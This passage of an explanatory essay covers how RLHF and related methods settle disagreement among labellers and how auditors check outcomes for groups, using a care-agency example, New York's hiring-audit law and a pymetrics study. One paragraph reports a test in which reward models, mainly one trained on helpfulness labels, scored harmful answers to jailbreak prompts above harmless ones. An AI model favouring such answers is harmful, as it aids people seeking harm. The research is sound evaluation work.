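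Distortion also measures only the average. Nash learning would choose P for the care agency because P beats each of the other policies. The villagers would then do worse than under the Borda count.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all users' votes between pairs of answers. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked language model could therefore be considerably less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

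### A randomly drawn labeller

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe how *anonymous* RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, affects each person and not only the average. Under their assumptions, each person's expected welfare is the same as if the system picked a labeller at random for each question and gave the answer that labeller would choose.

The result requires that each person's utility be a weighted sum of an answer's features, that the reward model use the same features, and that the training questions match those the system receives in use. The system must also choose answers with the probabilities it has learned, rather than always give the top-scoring one. The proof resembles step 2 of the Borda proof. At the lowest loss, the average features of the system's answers match those of the answers labellers chose. Welfare depends only on these averages, so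 everyone is as well off, in expectation, as if labellers had decided directly. The system may still answer an individual question differently from the labellers.

If people always choose what they prefer, and each has the same chance of being drawn whatever the question, this is the random dictatorship described earlier, and nobody can gain by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a different system, which picks the output with the highest Borda score, and warn that it gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. Even under random drawing, answering honestly is no longer the best strategy once people answer erratically. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a labeller who would naturally choose her favourite 70% of the time does better by choosing it every time.

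A minority's influence depends on its share of the labels, however much it has at stake. If the care agency asks all hundred clients to choose between P and Q, the trained system picks P 60% of the time, and each villager expects to lose 3.6 points. If the labels came from the phone app, which no villager uses, P's share would rise to two-thirds, because sixty of the remaining ninety clients prefer it. When developers recruit labellers, they therefore set how much weight each person's preferences get, even if they never discuss it.

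Many developers train further towards the top-scoring answer, which removes the minority's share as well. A system trained only on comparisons between P and Q would then choose P every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these effects for 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, using preferences they estimated from each person's comparisons of chatbot answers. RLHF left some people worse off than if the system had picked between answers at random. Maximising total welfare directly also left some people worse off than random choice, but that method at least counts their losses in full.

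Minorities sometimes win. The Borda count ranked Q above P, which spared the villagers, and in the example with answers a, b and c, two people in 10,000 got the answer they preferred even though everyone else disagreed. The outcome depends on which options people compare and how often, and few developers consider minorities when they choose these comparisons.

### Whether the disagreement is real

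The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is consistent with very different patterns of disagreement. It would arise if every comparison split people 84 to 16, or if people were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. In the second case, more than half of the comparisons have no majority answer. The figure alone therefore can't establish that labellers mostly agree and that the remaining disagreement is carelessness, as a developer might argue.

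Noise could also explain much of the disagreement. If two people with identical views each departed from their usual answer 14% of the time, about as often as participants did on controversial pairs in the kidney studies, they would agree with each other only 76% of the time. Judging chatbot answers is a different task, but 73% agreement does not prove that people hold different values.

RLHF copes well with disagreement that is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank outputs by average utility when the random variation in people's judgements is independent across outputs and has the same distribution for each, except for some unusual distributions. The disagreement among the care agency's clients is not random in this way, because whether a client prefers P depends on where she lives.

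The amount of real disagreement seems to depend on the subject. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of preferences to each person in their four datasets. In the data on kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly wanted the same things, though to different degrees. In the data on chatbot answers and self-driving cars, they often wanted opposite things. This evidence is less direct than asking the same people repeatedly, but it suggests that chatbot developers have more reason to worry about disagreement than the food charity did.

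Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case in which they knew the source of the disagreement. Anthropic had published a dataset of comparisons in which some labellers chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models that gave each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, using data that didn't show which instruction the labellers had followed. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. This was 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on both. A second version of the method gave lower figures of 63%, 53% and 41%, so the exact levels mean little, but both versions gave the lowest figure for the combined labels, where the instructions conflicted.

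They also gave ordinary reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The labellers had answered two different questions, so more labels of the same kind would not have removed the conflict.

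## Training a system to a chosen rule with limits on harm

Developers can choose a rule for settling disagreements and train the system to follow it, so that the training method doesn't settle them by accident. The available methods need different data and differ greatly in how they treat a small group with a lot to lose.

### A weighted sum of separate rewards

The most direct method is to train one reward model for each group of people, or for each aim such as helpfulness or safety, and add up the scores:

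objective = sum over groups of (weight × the group's average reward) − penalty for moving away from the original model

Developers need comparisons that record which group each answer came from, but the weights are then visible and anyone can dispute them. If the care agency's three reward models reproduced the welfare numbers exactly and each group were weighted by its size, the system would learn P. To change that result, the agency would have to count each villager more than 1.5 times.

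Reward models fitted to comparisons won't reproduce the welfare numbers, though. If villagers answered erratically, their reward model would show only small differences between the policies, and they would lose influence for a reason unrelated to how much is at stake for them.

Zhou and colleagues' objection to single scores also applies, since a big enough gain in town can still outweigh any loss in the villages. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing rewards also makes training unstable, and training several reward models before the reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *MPO* proposes a process that needs less compute and mixes preferences after training.

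### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sum with maximin, training the language model to make the lowest reward among the groups as high as possible, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

Their method does not require anyone to label the groups in advance. An algorithm called *expectation-maximisation* estimates which group each person belongs to, fits a reward model to each group's answers, uses those models to improve the estimates, and repeats. This requires each person to answer more than one question. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per person can't show which of two answers an egalitarian rule should prefer, though two per person are enough under fairly mild conditions.

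Chakraborty and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about ordinary RLHF. It compares how well a group does under a single shared reward with how well it would do under a model trained for that group alone. When a group's preferences are unusual enough, the gap is at least

constant × distinctiveness × (1 − the group's share of the population)

With two groups, distinctiveness is the distance between their preferences. For equally distinctive groups, the guaranteed gap is 2.25 times as large for a group with 10% of the population as for one with 60%. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but no single model, including one trained with maximin, could be ideal for every group. The theorem gives good reason to worry about small groups but less reason to choose maximin over another way of protecting them.

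In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews. Most of the people in the data wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text but didn't account for length. They report that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and on the larger Tulu2-7B. But a review can be both short and positive, so the two groups' preferences didn't really conflict, whereas the care agency can't give the villages more without taking something from the town.

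With accurate welfare numbers for all three groups, maximin picks R for the agency when applied to changes from today's service. That result could easily change if the algorithm sorted people into only two groups. It might then put the suburbs and villages together, since both prefer Q to P. The combined group would average −0.75 under P, 1.5 under Q and about 1.4 under R, and maximin would pick Q.

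The other problem is that comparisons alone can't set the zero point of a reward model's scores, because they determine only the differences between scores. The villagers' model would fit their answers equally well with two points added to every score, but the villagers would then look better off and the choice would change from R to Q.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a *preference model* in place of a reward model. It takes two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then train the language model π with this objective, where π′ is any rival:

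choose π to maximise the lowest value, over all π′, of the chance that people prefer π's answer to π′'s

In practice, training compares the model's answers with those from a blend of its current and original versions, and uses the preference model's estimate as the reward. Developers need only ordinary comparisons and don't have to know who made them. Because the preference model compares each pair of answers directly, its estimates depend much less on which answers people compared than a reward model's scores do.

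The benefit is clearest when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 32% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 34% prefer 1 to 3, and 34% prefer 3 to 2, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Ordinary RLHF gives answer 1 every time. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it gives answer 2 every time. With the same shift, Nash learning only slightly changes how often it gives answers 1, 2 and 3, from 34%, 34% and 32% of the time to 33%, 33% and 34%.

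Without a cycle, this advantage disappears. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, Nash learning always gives that answer, even if the majority is 51%.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising online posts and had another language model compare the summaries with those of an RLHF baseline. The test shows that the method can train a working model, but it does not show how minorities fare under it. The more recent *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) makes the idea easier to try because it leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several answers, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and calculates how often to give each answer. Sampling 50 answers requires comparing 1,225 pairs for each request.

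### Matching the spread of opinion

Some methods try to preserve disagreement rather than pick a single winner. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which Halpern and colleagues summarise, fits a small collection of reward models, called an *ensemble*, to ordinary comparisons between answers. The aim is for the share of models that score one answer above another to match the share of people who prefer it. Developers don't have to sort people into groups, and each reward model can still represent a coherent view.

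For the care agency, ten reward models would be enough. Six could rank the policies as the town does, three as the suburbs do and one as the villages do. However, a different ensemble fits the comparisons just as well:

| Ranking | Ensemble that follows the real groups | Another ensemble with the same comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 6 | 5 |
| P, R, Q | 0 | 1 |
| Q, R, P | 3 | 4 |
| R, Q, P | 1 | 0 |

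In both columns, six in ten models rank P above Q, six rank P above R, and nine rank Q above R. But no model in the second ensemble has the villagers' ranking. An ensemble can therefore reproduce every comparison and still leave out the people it was supposed to represent.

A chatbot can use an ensemble to show several answers side by side, but the scheduler has to send out one set of rounds. It would therefore have to pick a model from the ensemble at random and follow it.

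Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from the fact that comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each option first. They work out which shares are possible and then choose probabilities that come close to them. Their *population-proportional alignment* condition is:

chance of choosing a group's favourite ÷ the group's share of the population ≥ α

Here a group is everyone with the same first choice. If α is 1, each group's favourite gets at least its full share. Ordinary RLHF and Nash learning can't guarantee any positive α, because both may give a minority's favourite no share.

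The agency's comparisons are consistent with 50–60% of clients ranking P first, 30–40% ranking Q first and 0–10% ranking R first. A simple way to meet the condition is to take the highest possible share for each policy and scale the three down until they add up to 100%. The scheduler would then use P about 55% of the time, Q 36% and R 9%. Whatever the true shares are within those ranges, each policy's share of use would be at least ten-elevenths of the share of clients who rank it first.

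Kim and colleagues also limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. At the strictest setting, a tenth of the population can never push the chance that its favourite is chosen above 10%. Developers who want less randomness can adjust the method to move it towards the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues tested the method on recommendations and on language models.

Proportionality doesn't help the villagers much, though it sounds fair to them. It counts only first choices, so it ignores that they would be content with Q and badly hurt by P. The next table shows what each method would do for the agency if the agency had accurate data.

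| Method | What developers need | Policy used | Average change for each villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, everyone equal | Rewards on a common scale | P | −6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Groups and a common zero point | R | +1 |
| Nash learning | Comparisons | P | −6 |
| Ensemble, drawn at random | Comparisons | P 60%, Q 30%, R 10% | −3.5 |
| Proportional, scaled as above | Comparisons | P 55%, Q 36%, R 9% | −3.2 |

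Maximin is the only rule that spares the villagers, but it gives up 95 of the 210 points available. An agency might reasonably want a compromise in which it decides how much loss is too much and does as much good as it can within that limit.

### Harm floors and the impact vector

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this for a system that repeatedly chooses between two options. They describe each option by its features and summarise the whole system by an *impact vector*, which has one number per feature:

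impact = average over questions of (chance of choosing the first option − ½) × (first option's features − second option's features)

A person's welfare is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much she cares about that feature.

Suppose the scheduler chooses between P and Q each night, and the features are the points that each group gets. Moving from Q to P changes these by +2 for the town, −1 for the suburbs and −6 for the villages. If the scheduler picks P on 60% of nights, its impact compared with tossing a coin every night is 0.1 times those numbers, or +0.2, −0.1 and −0.6. A villager cares only about the last number, so her welfare is −0.6.

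Welfare is a complicated function of a model's internal parameters but a very simple function of the impact vector. The possible impacts also form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Designers can therefore choose the welfare they want people to have and then work back to a model that produces it. Almost every possible impact corresponds to a model. The exceptions are at the edge of the set, where the system always gives the same answer to a question. A model can get arbitrarily close to these impacts but cannot reach them.

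Adding a harm floor turns the choice into a *linear programme*, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

- maximise the sum over people of weight × welfare
- while keeping each person's welfare at or above her floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which some people count extra. A person may get extra weight if she would otherwise fall below her floor, but gets none if she ends up above it. The extra weight measures how much total welfare the designer gives up by raising that person's floor slightly.

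### What a floor costs the care agency

Suppose the agency decides that no villager may average more than one point below today's service. Each villager loses six points when the scheduler uses P and nothing when it uses Q, so the scheduler can use P one time in six and Q otherwise. The total gain is then 180 + 30 ÷ 6 = 185 points. Using R as well would lower the total.

If the agency allows each villager to lose one more point, it can use P another sixth of the time, which adds 5 points to the total. With ten villagers, that is a gain of half a point for each point a villager loses. The floor therefore has the same effect as counting each villager 1.5 times, the weight at which P and Q tie.

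| Lowest average change allowed for a villager | Policies used | Total gain | Weight of each villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | P always | 210 | 1 to 1.5 |
| −3 | P and Q equally | 195 | 1.5 |
| −1 | P one time in six, otherwise Q | 185 | 1.5 |
| 0 | Q always | 180 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| +0.5 | Q and R equally | 147.5 | 7.5 |
| +1 | R always | 115 | 7.5 or more |

Raising the floor for the villagers from −1 to 0, where they are as well off as today, means giving up 5 points, while raising it from 0 to +1 means giving up 65. A planner who sees the table will probably set the floor at zero or slightly below it, and doesn't need a theory of how much a villager should count to do so.

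The table also shows why stating the floor is better than setting the equivalent weight. The floor determines how often to use P and Q. At a weight of exactly 1.5, P and Q score the same, so training only on the weighted sum doesn't favor using P one time in six over always using it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' floor applies to expected welfare, averaged over all the questions a system faces. On the days when the scheduler uses P, each villager is still six points worse off, and if that means going without medicine, five good days don't make up for it. If the agency instead drew lots once and kept the result, each villager would have a one in six chance of losing six points permanently. To protect villagers every day, the agency would have to rule out P.

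Wojtowicz and colleagues measure harm against choosing at random, so a floor of zero means only that a person does no worse than under a coin toss. For the agency, a coin toss between P and Q leaves each villager three points below today's service. If all hundred clients had a floor of zero, the scheduler would have to toss the coin, because townspeople fall below the floor if it uses P less than half the time and everyone else does if it uses P more. A system that answers many questions can meet the floors in more ways, since people can lose on one question and gain on another. A designer can also set the floors higher. For the villagers, a floor of +2 relative to the coin toss is a floor of −1 relative to today's service.

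Some floors cannot be met together. If the townspeople were promised an average gain of three points, the scheduler would have to use P at least half the time, which would break the villages' floor of −1. People can also exaggerate their losses. If the villagers claimed to lose 12 points under P, the scheduler would use it only one time in twelve.

Designers can instead let the acceptable loss depend on how much others gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this *public spirit* and give it a level g between 0 and 1. A person accepts a change if:

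(1 − g) × her loss ≤ g × the average gain

Moving from Q to P takes 6 points from each villager and raises the average by 0.3, so villagers would accept it only if g were at least 0.95, and hardly anyone is that public-spirited. The formula seems a fair way to explain to the town why the villages object.

### The test on 2,387 people

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried harm floors on the 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset. Some of these people had done worse than under random choice, both with RLHF and when the system maximised total welfare. A strategyproof version equivalent to random dictatorship also harmed some of them, and its total welfare was 26% below the best achievable. With a floor in place, nobody fell below it. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose towards zero, and most of that drop came from a few people whose floors forced the system to change. If one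 of those people left the dataset, everybody else did better.

Nobody fell below the floor, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers checked the floors against the same estimated preferences they had used to set them. They also calculated the best impact directly instead of training a language model to produce it. The useful finding is that protecting everyone meant accommodating a few people. It is hard to tell whether those few had unusual needs or the researchers had estimated their preferences badly. When the researchers split each person's answers in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation affected everyone else, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

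All of this assumes that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of fixed features. Designers can make this less restrictive by adding features such as the square of a waiting time, so that a long wait counts as disproportionately bad. But nothing can protect people from a loss that the features leave out. If no feature records whether a client sees the same carer, a floor won't stop the scheduler from sending a different carer every day. Welfare also adds up question by question, so a second missed visit in a week counts the same as the first unless the features record the first. The guarantees are only approximate if training changes the features, as it often does in language models.

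The researchers checked how much the assumption mattered by adding a squared term for every feature. This clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. If people's true preferences included the squared terms, a system that left them out would lose 1.1% of total welfare in the kidney data and 4.0% in the chatbot data. These losses are small, but a harm floor protects individuals. In the chatbot data, the two versions' estimates of how well each person did had a correlation of 0.79, so a designer could get the total nearly right and still protect some of the wrong people.

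### Distributing risk between road users

The same choice arises with self-driving cars. A car's planning software compares many possible paths each moment, and a path that is safer for the passenger can be more dangerous for a cyclist. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that estimates the risk each path poses to every road user, which is the chance of a collision multiplied by how badly it would hurt them.

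The planner combines five principles: keeping total risk low, giving priority to whoever is worst off, treating people equally, taking account of who is responsible for the danger, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. The first three can conflict, as in this invented example of a car overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. The numbers are expected serious injuries per million such manoeuvres.

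| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Leave more room | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Passing close has the lower total risk, but leaving more room is better for the person at greatest risk and spreads the risk more evenly. A planner that minimized a weighted sum of the total and the highest risk would pass close whenever the total had the larger weight. A limit of 3.5 per person would rule out passing close, whatever the weights. In reality the car could usually stay behind the cyclist until the road was clear, and a planner that never considered waiting would make both paths look more acceptable than they are.

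Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Simulation is the sensible place to start, but it can't show that the estimated risks match those on real roads, and all five principles depend on those estimates.

A limit on each manoeuvre has the opposite weakness to the agency's average. It caps the risk to the cyclist from each passing car, but not her total risk from all of them. If a hundred cars overtake her on the way to work and each imposes a risk of 3 in a million, her total risk is about 300 in a million, even though no car exceeds the limit.

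## Auditing what each group gets

A harm floor protects people only if the estimates behind it are right, so somebody has to check what each group gets once the system is running. An auditor can do this in five steps:

1. Choose the groups to compare, including combinations such as older women.
2. Choose the outcome to measure.
3. Calculate the outcome for each group and compare the results.
4. Estimate how much of any difference could be due to chance.
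5. Compare the difference with a limit, agreed before anyone saw the data, beyond which the operator must change the system.

Suppose the care agency has promised that no villager will average more than one point below today's service. As a proxy for welfare, the auditor counts the clients who went without help with their medicines at least once last month. She finds three among the ten villagers and nine among the other ninety clients, or 30% against 10%. With so few villagers, the 95% confidence interval for this 20-point gap (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −9 to +49 percentage points, so chance could explain the whole difference.

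An auditor who acted only on statistically clear differences would almost never act for a group of ten. In this case, the auditor can telephone the three villagers who missed their medicines and find out why nobody came. It also helps if the agency has agreed in advance to investigate whenever villagers miss their medicines twice as often as other clients. Otherwise, its managers could blame the result on a month of bad weather.

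### Choosing groups and outcomes

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss people who lose out because of a combination of characteristics. Suppose a hiring tool screens equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If it selects 30% of Black women and White men, and 70% of Black men and White women, then it selects half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the White applicants.

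Combining characteristics quickly produces small groups, though. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 groups, and three age bands would raise that to 42. An auditor who tests 42 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if the tool treats everyone alike. She can demand stronger evidence for each group, but will then miss more real differences.

Some of the people who lose out may be missing from the data. Devpolicy, a blog on development policy, describes how Togo used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who got emergency payments during the pandemic. In the rural programme, this method found 47% of poor people, compared with 33% when officials chose by area. But 15% of people lived in households without a phone. They risked getting nothing however accurate the model became, and an audit of phone users alone would have missed them.

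The same records can also look good or bad depending on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If 99% of visits in town and 97% of visits in the villages take place, the villages' success rate is 98% of the town's, but their failure rate is three times as high. Counting failures is usually more informative when a single failure can do serious harm.

### The impact ratio and New York's Local Law 144

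The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) made audits of this kind compulsory for some hiring software. An employer may not use a tool that largely decides who advances in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate an *impact ratio* for each group:

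impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

She does this separately for the sexes, for ethnic groups and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, she uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss large differences among the highest scorers. An employer who interviews only the top 5% could have good ratios at the median and still interview almost nobody from one group.

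Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.80. The gap is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +15. The data are compatible with a tool that slightly favours women and with one whose true impact ratio is below 0.6. With the same rates and about 420 people in each group, the interval would just exclude zero.

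*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the *four-fifths rule*, the usual test under federal employment guidance. A tool has an "adverse impact" on a group if the group's ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The tool in the example passes both parts of the test, but 400 applicants are too few to establish that it treats men and women equally.

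The city's rule contains a worked example that shows how this affects small groups. Of the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity in the example, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected seven of these 17 women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, provided she explains why and reports the group's numbers. This is reasonable for a single audit, since a ratio based on 17 people means little. But the same group's ratio could be left out of every audit, and a real disadvantage would then go unnoticed.

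The law also sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer who published that figure could keep using the tool under this law, although rejected applicants could still sue under other laws. New York therefore requires the measurement but omits the last of the five steps, setting a limit beyond which something has to change. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

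Few employers seem to have published audits of their tools. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in New York, which found that 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.80. Employers whose tools did badly have the strongest reason not to post, so we can infer little about tools in general from these results.

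The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets that description, and outsiders usually can't check.

The city has not checked very well either. The state's chief auditor, Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its enforcement in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own department had found one. He called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 100 Percent Bronx's summary of his announcement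 (2025) adds that officials had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing about their use of AI. The department has agreed to adopt most of his recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Hiring tools that pass overall and fail for particular jobs

Better enforcement would not help if the audits missed the problem. Bommasani and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, studied job applications that employers screened with software from the company pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants whose results resemble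 the employees'. Employers usually reject the rest without anyone reviewing their applications.

The data cover about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers first calculated impact ratios for all positions together, as pymetrics had done in its own earlier study. They then tested each position separately, since American guidance on discrimination applies to particular jobs. In the table, a position counts as having an adverse impact if it fails both parts of the federal test, after a correction for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions.

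| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Impact ratio, all positions together | Positions with an adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every group passes comfortably when the figures are pooled, but 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on their group. If those positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

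Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with a hypothetical model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. This could happen, but the published figures suggest a less symmetrical pattern, because very few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. The averages probably looked acceptable because most positions had small gaps and a minority had large ones.

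Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from each model before clients used it. Outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training included a limit on adverse impact. A limit that holds for the training data may not hold for later applicants, so a check before launch cannot replace one afterwards.

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure adverse impact separately for each position. They point out that the guidance for Local Law 144 seems to allow pooled data instead, because in the city's example a vendor combines data from several employers. Pooling helps when a group is too small to study in any single job. Even in this very large dataset, the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, because they required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. An auditor can report both pooled and separate results, since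 pooled data can reveal a small disadvantage present in every job and separate tests can reveal a large one in a few jobs.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race, which the researchers think led them to undercount the problem. They had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not say whether the models chose good candidates. They also couldn't tell whether another method would have served employers as well with less adverse impact, a question that can matter in court. The models in the study scored games, and models that read CVs may behave differently.

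Comparing groups by impact ratio also misses people whom every employer rejects, because those people need not share a race or sex. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If the rejections had been independent, each with the average chance of 42%, the models would have rejected around 3% for all four. The difference is probably because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one set of results can count against an applicant many times. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each person. But on a realistic pattern of applications, a person would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

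*Applied and Filtered* found another way that overall figures can mislead. At Barcelona's employment agency, overall hiring rates for registered men and women showed no sign of discrimination. The researchers then followed candidates through each stage, including the staff's choice of search keywords, the software's filtering, the manual shortlist and the employer's decision, and found five disparities. They argue that overall and stage-by-stage results usually differ in this way. Data from one agency can't establish that, but an auditor who already has the records loses little by checking each stage.

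### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. If a larger share of one group meets the standard, a perfectly accurate system will select that group at a higher rate. Many auditors therefore compare errors instead, but this raises a different problem.

Suppose a city uses software to flag welfare applications that contain serious mistakes. The *base rate* is the share of a group's applications that contain a serious mistake. The *detection rate* is the share of those applications that the software flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged applications that contain a serious mistake. The *false-positive rate* is the share of applications without a serious mistake that the software flags. Here are two groups of 1,000 applicants with the same precision and detection rate.

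| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious mistakes (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Serious mistakes flagged (detection rate) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Correct flags (precision) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Sound applications wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A person in group 1 who filled in her form correctly is four times as likely to face an investigation as a similar person in group 2. Nobody can remove this difference by improving the software while keeping the other figures as they are, because together they determine it:

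false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out this relation in a 2017 paper on predicting reoffending, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or if the software never flags anyone wrongly, but neither is common.

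The city could give both groups a false-positive rate of 5%. If precision stayed at 80%, the software could then detect only 100 of the 500 serious mistakes in group 1, against 160 of 200 in group 2. Alternatively, the city could raise group 2's false-positive rate to 20%. If the detection rate stayed at 80%, half of the flags in that group would then be wrong. Someone has to decide which inequality is easiest to justify, and that depends on what a flag does to people. The case for protecting people who did nothing wrong is strong if a flag leads to a distressing investigation, but if it brings an offer of help, missing someone who needs it may be worse.

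The base rates may also be wrong. If investigators have always looked harder at group 1, they will have found more mistakes there. Part of what looks like an unavoidable conflict would then come from the records. Before accepting that the groups differ, the auditor should find out how the city established that an application contained a mistake.

### Comparing welfare in place of error rates

One response to this conflict is for auditors to stop trying to equalise errors and instead ask how well off the system leaves each group. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose something close to this when they ask auditors to examine who receives a system's benefits and savings, and who is burdened by delays, paperwork and appeals.

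Comparing welfare instead of false-positive rates can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose a wrongful investigation delays the first payment by a month. People in group 1, most of whom have savings, lose two points of welfare on average, while people in group 2 have no savings and lose ten. The 100 wrongful flags in group 1 then reduce welfare by 200 points in total, and the 40 in group 2 reduce it by 400. Group 1 has the stronger complaint if the audit compares false-positive rates, but group 2 does if it compares welfare.

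Comparing welfare also works when a system's task has no right answer. When the care agency's scheduler follows P, each villager loses six points. An error rate would not reflect this loss, because the scheduler has made no false prediction.

However, the auditor now has to justify the numbers two and ten. If people in group 2 lost four points, their total would be 160 and group 1 would again be worse off. Her results also depend on a baseline, such as what the same people would have experienced with a human caseworker. Some effects take years to appear, and an employer rarely learns what happened to the people it rejected.

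Measuring welfare can also miss a legitimate complaint. A man whom the city wrongly suspects of fraud has reason to object even if his money arrives on time and the city raises everyone's benefits to make up for the error. Error rates are a narrower measure, but an outsider with the records can check them by counting the errors.

The best approach is probably to count each kind of error, then estimate a range for how much it harms the people affected. In the example, the conclusion changes when the loss in group 2 falls below five points. If the auditor reports that threshold, readers who disagree about the harm can see which conclusion follows from their own view.

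### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these choices when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. A caseworker reviews each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. A city official told the reporters that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing by applicants.

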